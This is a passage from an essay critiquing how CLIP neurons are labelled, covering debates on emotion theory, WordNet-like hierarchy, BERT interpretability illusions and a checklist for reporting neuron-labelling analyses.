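Later studies haven't ended the argument. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) found that, of 13 emotion categories, actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little evidence that people in a small-scale society in Tanzania read faces in the supposedly universal way.

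Other researchers think the problem is having only six categories. In *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argue for a taxonomy with many more dimensions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) reports 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, based on 45,231 videos of people's reactions. In *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) describe the conclusions as still debated.

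An analyst can unintentionally take a side in this dispute when labeling a neuron. If a neuron responds to lowered brows and tight lips, the label "scowl" is accurate on every theory, but "anger" is accurate only if the expression indicates the feeling. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, and the people who wrote the text presumably described a scowling person as angry or grumpy without checking how the person felt. So "pictures that people would caption as grumpy" fairly describes what such a neuron detects. On that reading, the equation for "jealous" is about how people caption pictures, and it could be correct even if jealous people rarely look grumpy.

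The paper's link to psychology is slightly inaccurate. It relates the equations to the idea that basic emotions combine into complex ones, which a footnote identifies as the theory of constructed emotion. But that theory doesn't start from fixed basic emotions, and Barrett and colleagues place it at the opposite end of their chart of theories from the original basic-emotion view. Plutchik's wheel fits much better, since according to Cleveland Clinic it derives love from joy and trust, and remorse from sadness and disgust.

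Plutchik's sums also allow a test that the feeling wheels don't, because he proposed them long before CLIP existed. His eight core emotions form 28 pairs. An analyst could use pictures to identify neurons for each core emotion, then check whether sadness and disgust account for the attribution vector of "remorse" better than the other 27 pairs do. One success would have a 1 in 28 chance of being luck, but several would be unlikely to occur by chance.

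### The same questions about ImageNet

CLIP never received ImageNet's hierarchy as a training signal, as Goh and colleagues point out, but its training images came with text, and someone who posts a photograph of a magpie may well write "bird". A model learns to group magpies with jays from such captions almost as directly as it would from labels.

Looks are another possible source. Birds have beaks and feathers, so a network trained on images alone might also form a bird neuron.

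To measure the resemblance to WordNet, an analyst could take all 499,500 pairs of classes and correlate the number of neurons each pair shares with how close the two classes are in the hierarchy. A correlation well above the one obtained with shuffled class names would confirm the resemblance. Repeating the measurement with an image-only network such as DINO, and with the text vectors of the class names, would help to identify where the resemblance comes from. The most useful pairs are those whose visual similarity differs from their closeness in WordNet. For example, a killer whale looks like a great white shark, but WordNet classifies it as a mammal. The underwater neuron suggests that CLIP would group the whale with the shark.

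The paper's examples sit at a single level. Birds, dogs and string instruments are separate clusters, and none contains another. A hierarchy would need something like an animal neuron that supports both birds and dogs, plus narrower neurons within each. The region neurons come closer to this, but they belong to a different family. Evidence from versions of one model can suggest, but not establish, that hierarchy is a "universal feature of learning systems".

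### One neuron, several apparent meanings

All these equations and clusters depend on labels that someone chose by looking at what activates a neuron, and the labels can depend on where the examples came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* with neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. They looked at the sentences that activated it most strongly from each of three sources. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each set on its own looks like good evidence that the neuron represents a simple concept.

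To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were highly activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they changed from one collection of sentences to another. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. The study covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, too few to rule out a moderate difference in how easy they were to interpret, but its results give no reason to think that neurons were easier.

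This happens mostly because of how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences are close together, and the four collections occupy largely separate regions. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one small part of a collection and share a topic, and they differ from one collection to another. A few outliers can also dominate the top-ranked sentences. In the Quora collection, one question was among the top ten for 56 neurons, although the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant sentences.

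The result also depended on the annotator. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. A rate above 1 is possible because one set of sentences can contain several patterns.

Some meanings held up across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose through five bands. This happened for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than expected by chance. So BERT has some directions with a stable meaning, but most of the links between neurons and words found in one collection don't hold across all four.

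Bolukbasi and colleagues left images for future work. Two findings from vision-language models are similar to theirs but not the same. Even within one collection of images, CLIP's East Africa neuron responds to ethnicity at lower activations and to flags and country names at higher ones. In three generative models, the "disgust" direction that Xing and colleagues derived from one collection of faces had a different position relative to the other emotions than the directions derived from other sources. A direct test would find the ten images that most activate CLIP's success neuron in separate collections of sports photographs, business stock photographs, film stills and internet memes. Different people would then label each set. If their labels were "trophies", "suits", "weddings" and "success", the equation for jealousy would need a more careful term for this neuron.

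Researchers also use "illusion" for other problems. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) warns that simplified versions of a network can lead to misleading conclusions, which is relevant to a formula for CLIP that ignores differences between image positions. But the word can be too strong. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes a claim that changing activations along chosen directions can create illusions, arguing that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under the definition used. For neuron labels, it is enough to say that a label is wrong if it fails on images the model might plausibly receive.

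### What the CLIP authors did to prevent over-reading

This audit is possible largely because Goh and colleagues disclosed so much. They report the cleaning by hand, the templates and the cherry-picked texts. They avoid the term "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to over-interpret the neurons. They warn against inferring feelings from cues, citing a review by Barrett and colleagues. OpenAI states that a simple neuron-level analysis can't fully document the model's behaviour. It also released the weights and a catalogue of visualisations for every neuron in the version of CLIP with the published equations.

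Some of the researchers' checks were good. For the neurons they studied most closely, they drew images from held-out data with the same distribution as CLIP's training data, which reduces the risk of a narrow collection. While labelling images for the Trump neuron, they noticed that pictures related to black and gay rights strongly inhibited it, but they had only four such pictures. They then took the top ten web search images for each subject, before looking at any activations, and found that these reliably inhibited the neuron too. The emotion equations would also benefit from being tested on images chosen before looking at activations.

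A group can also be useful without being a unit that CLIP itself uses. "Jealous = success + grumpy" is a compact hypothesis that could easily prove false. It predicts that adding a rival's trophy to a picture of a scowling person will raise the match with "jealous" more than the match with "angry". The finance neuron had already proved useful in this way, by leading researchers to the dollar-sign attack. The labels were misleading only when readers, or sometimes the researchers, treated the hypothesis as a finding about how CLIP understands emotion.

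### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|
| The full list of words or classes, and the group after adding near-synonyms and removing some words | The group reflects the comparison words more than the concept |
| Every prompt, and the group with each prompt left out | First-person prompts turn jealousy into envy |
| The strength of the penalty, the order in which neurons enter, and the group's share of the score | A short equation hides many small contributions |
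| The neurons removed by hand, the rule for removing them, and a refit without them | The remaining weights depend on neurons the reader can't see |
| Each neuron's examples from several image collections, across its range of activations | "Success" fits only one collection, or only the strongest responses |
| The visible cue separately from the inferred feeling, such as "scowl" and "anger" | The label assumes one side of a dispute about emotion |
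| Results for every concept or for a random sample, with the failures | Readers see only the equations that make sense |
| The number of factors, fixed in advance, and an agreement score corrected for chance | Some chart will match whatever number the analyst picks |
| The same analysis on text vectors alone and on an image-only network | Structure from captions or from looks passes for structure in CLIP's neurons |
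| Blind labels for random directions and random images, with the labellers' rate of agreement | People find patterns that any direction would produce |
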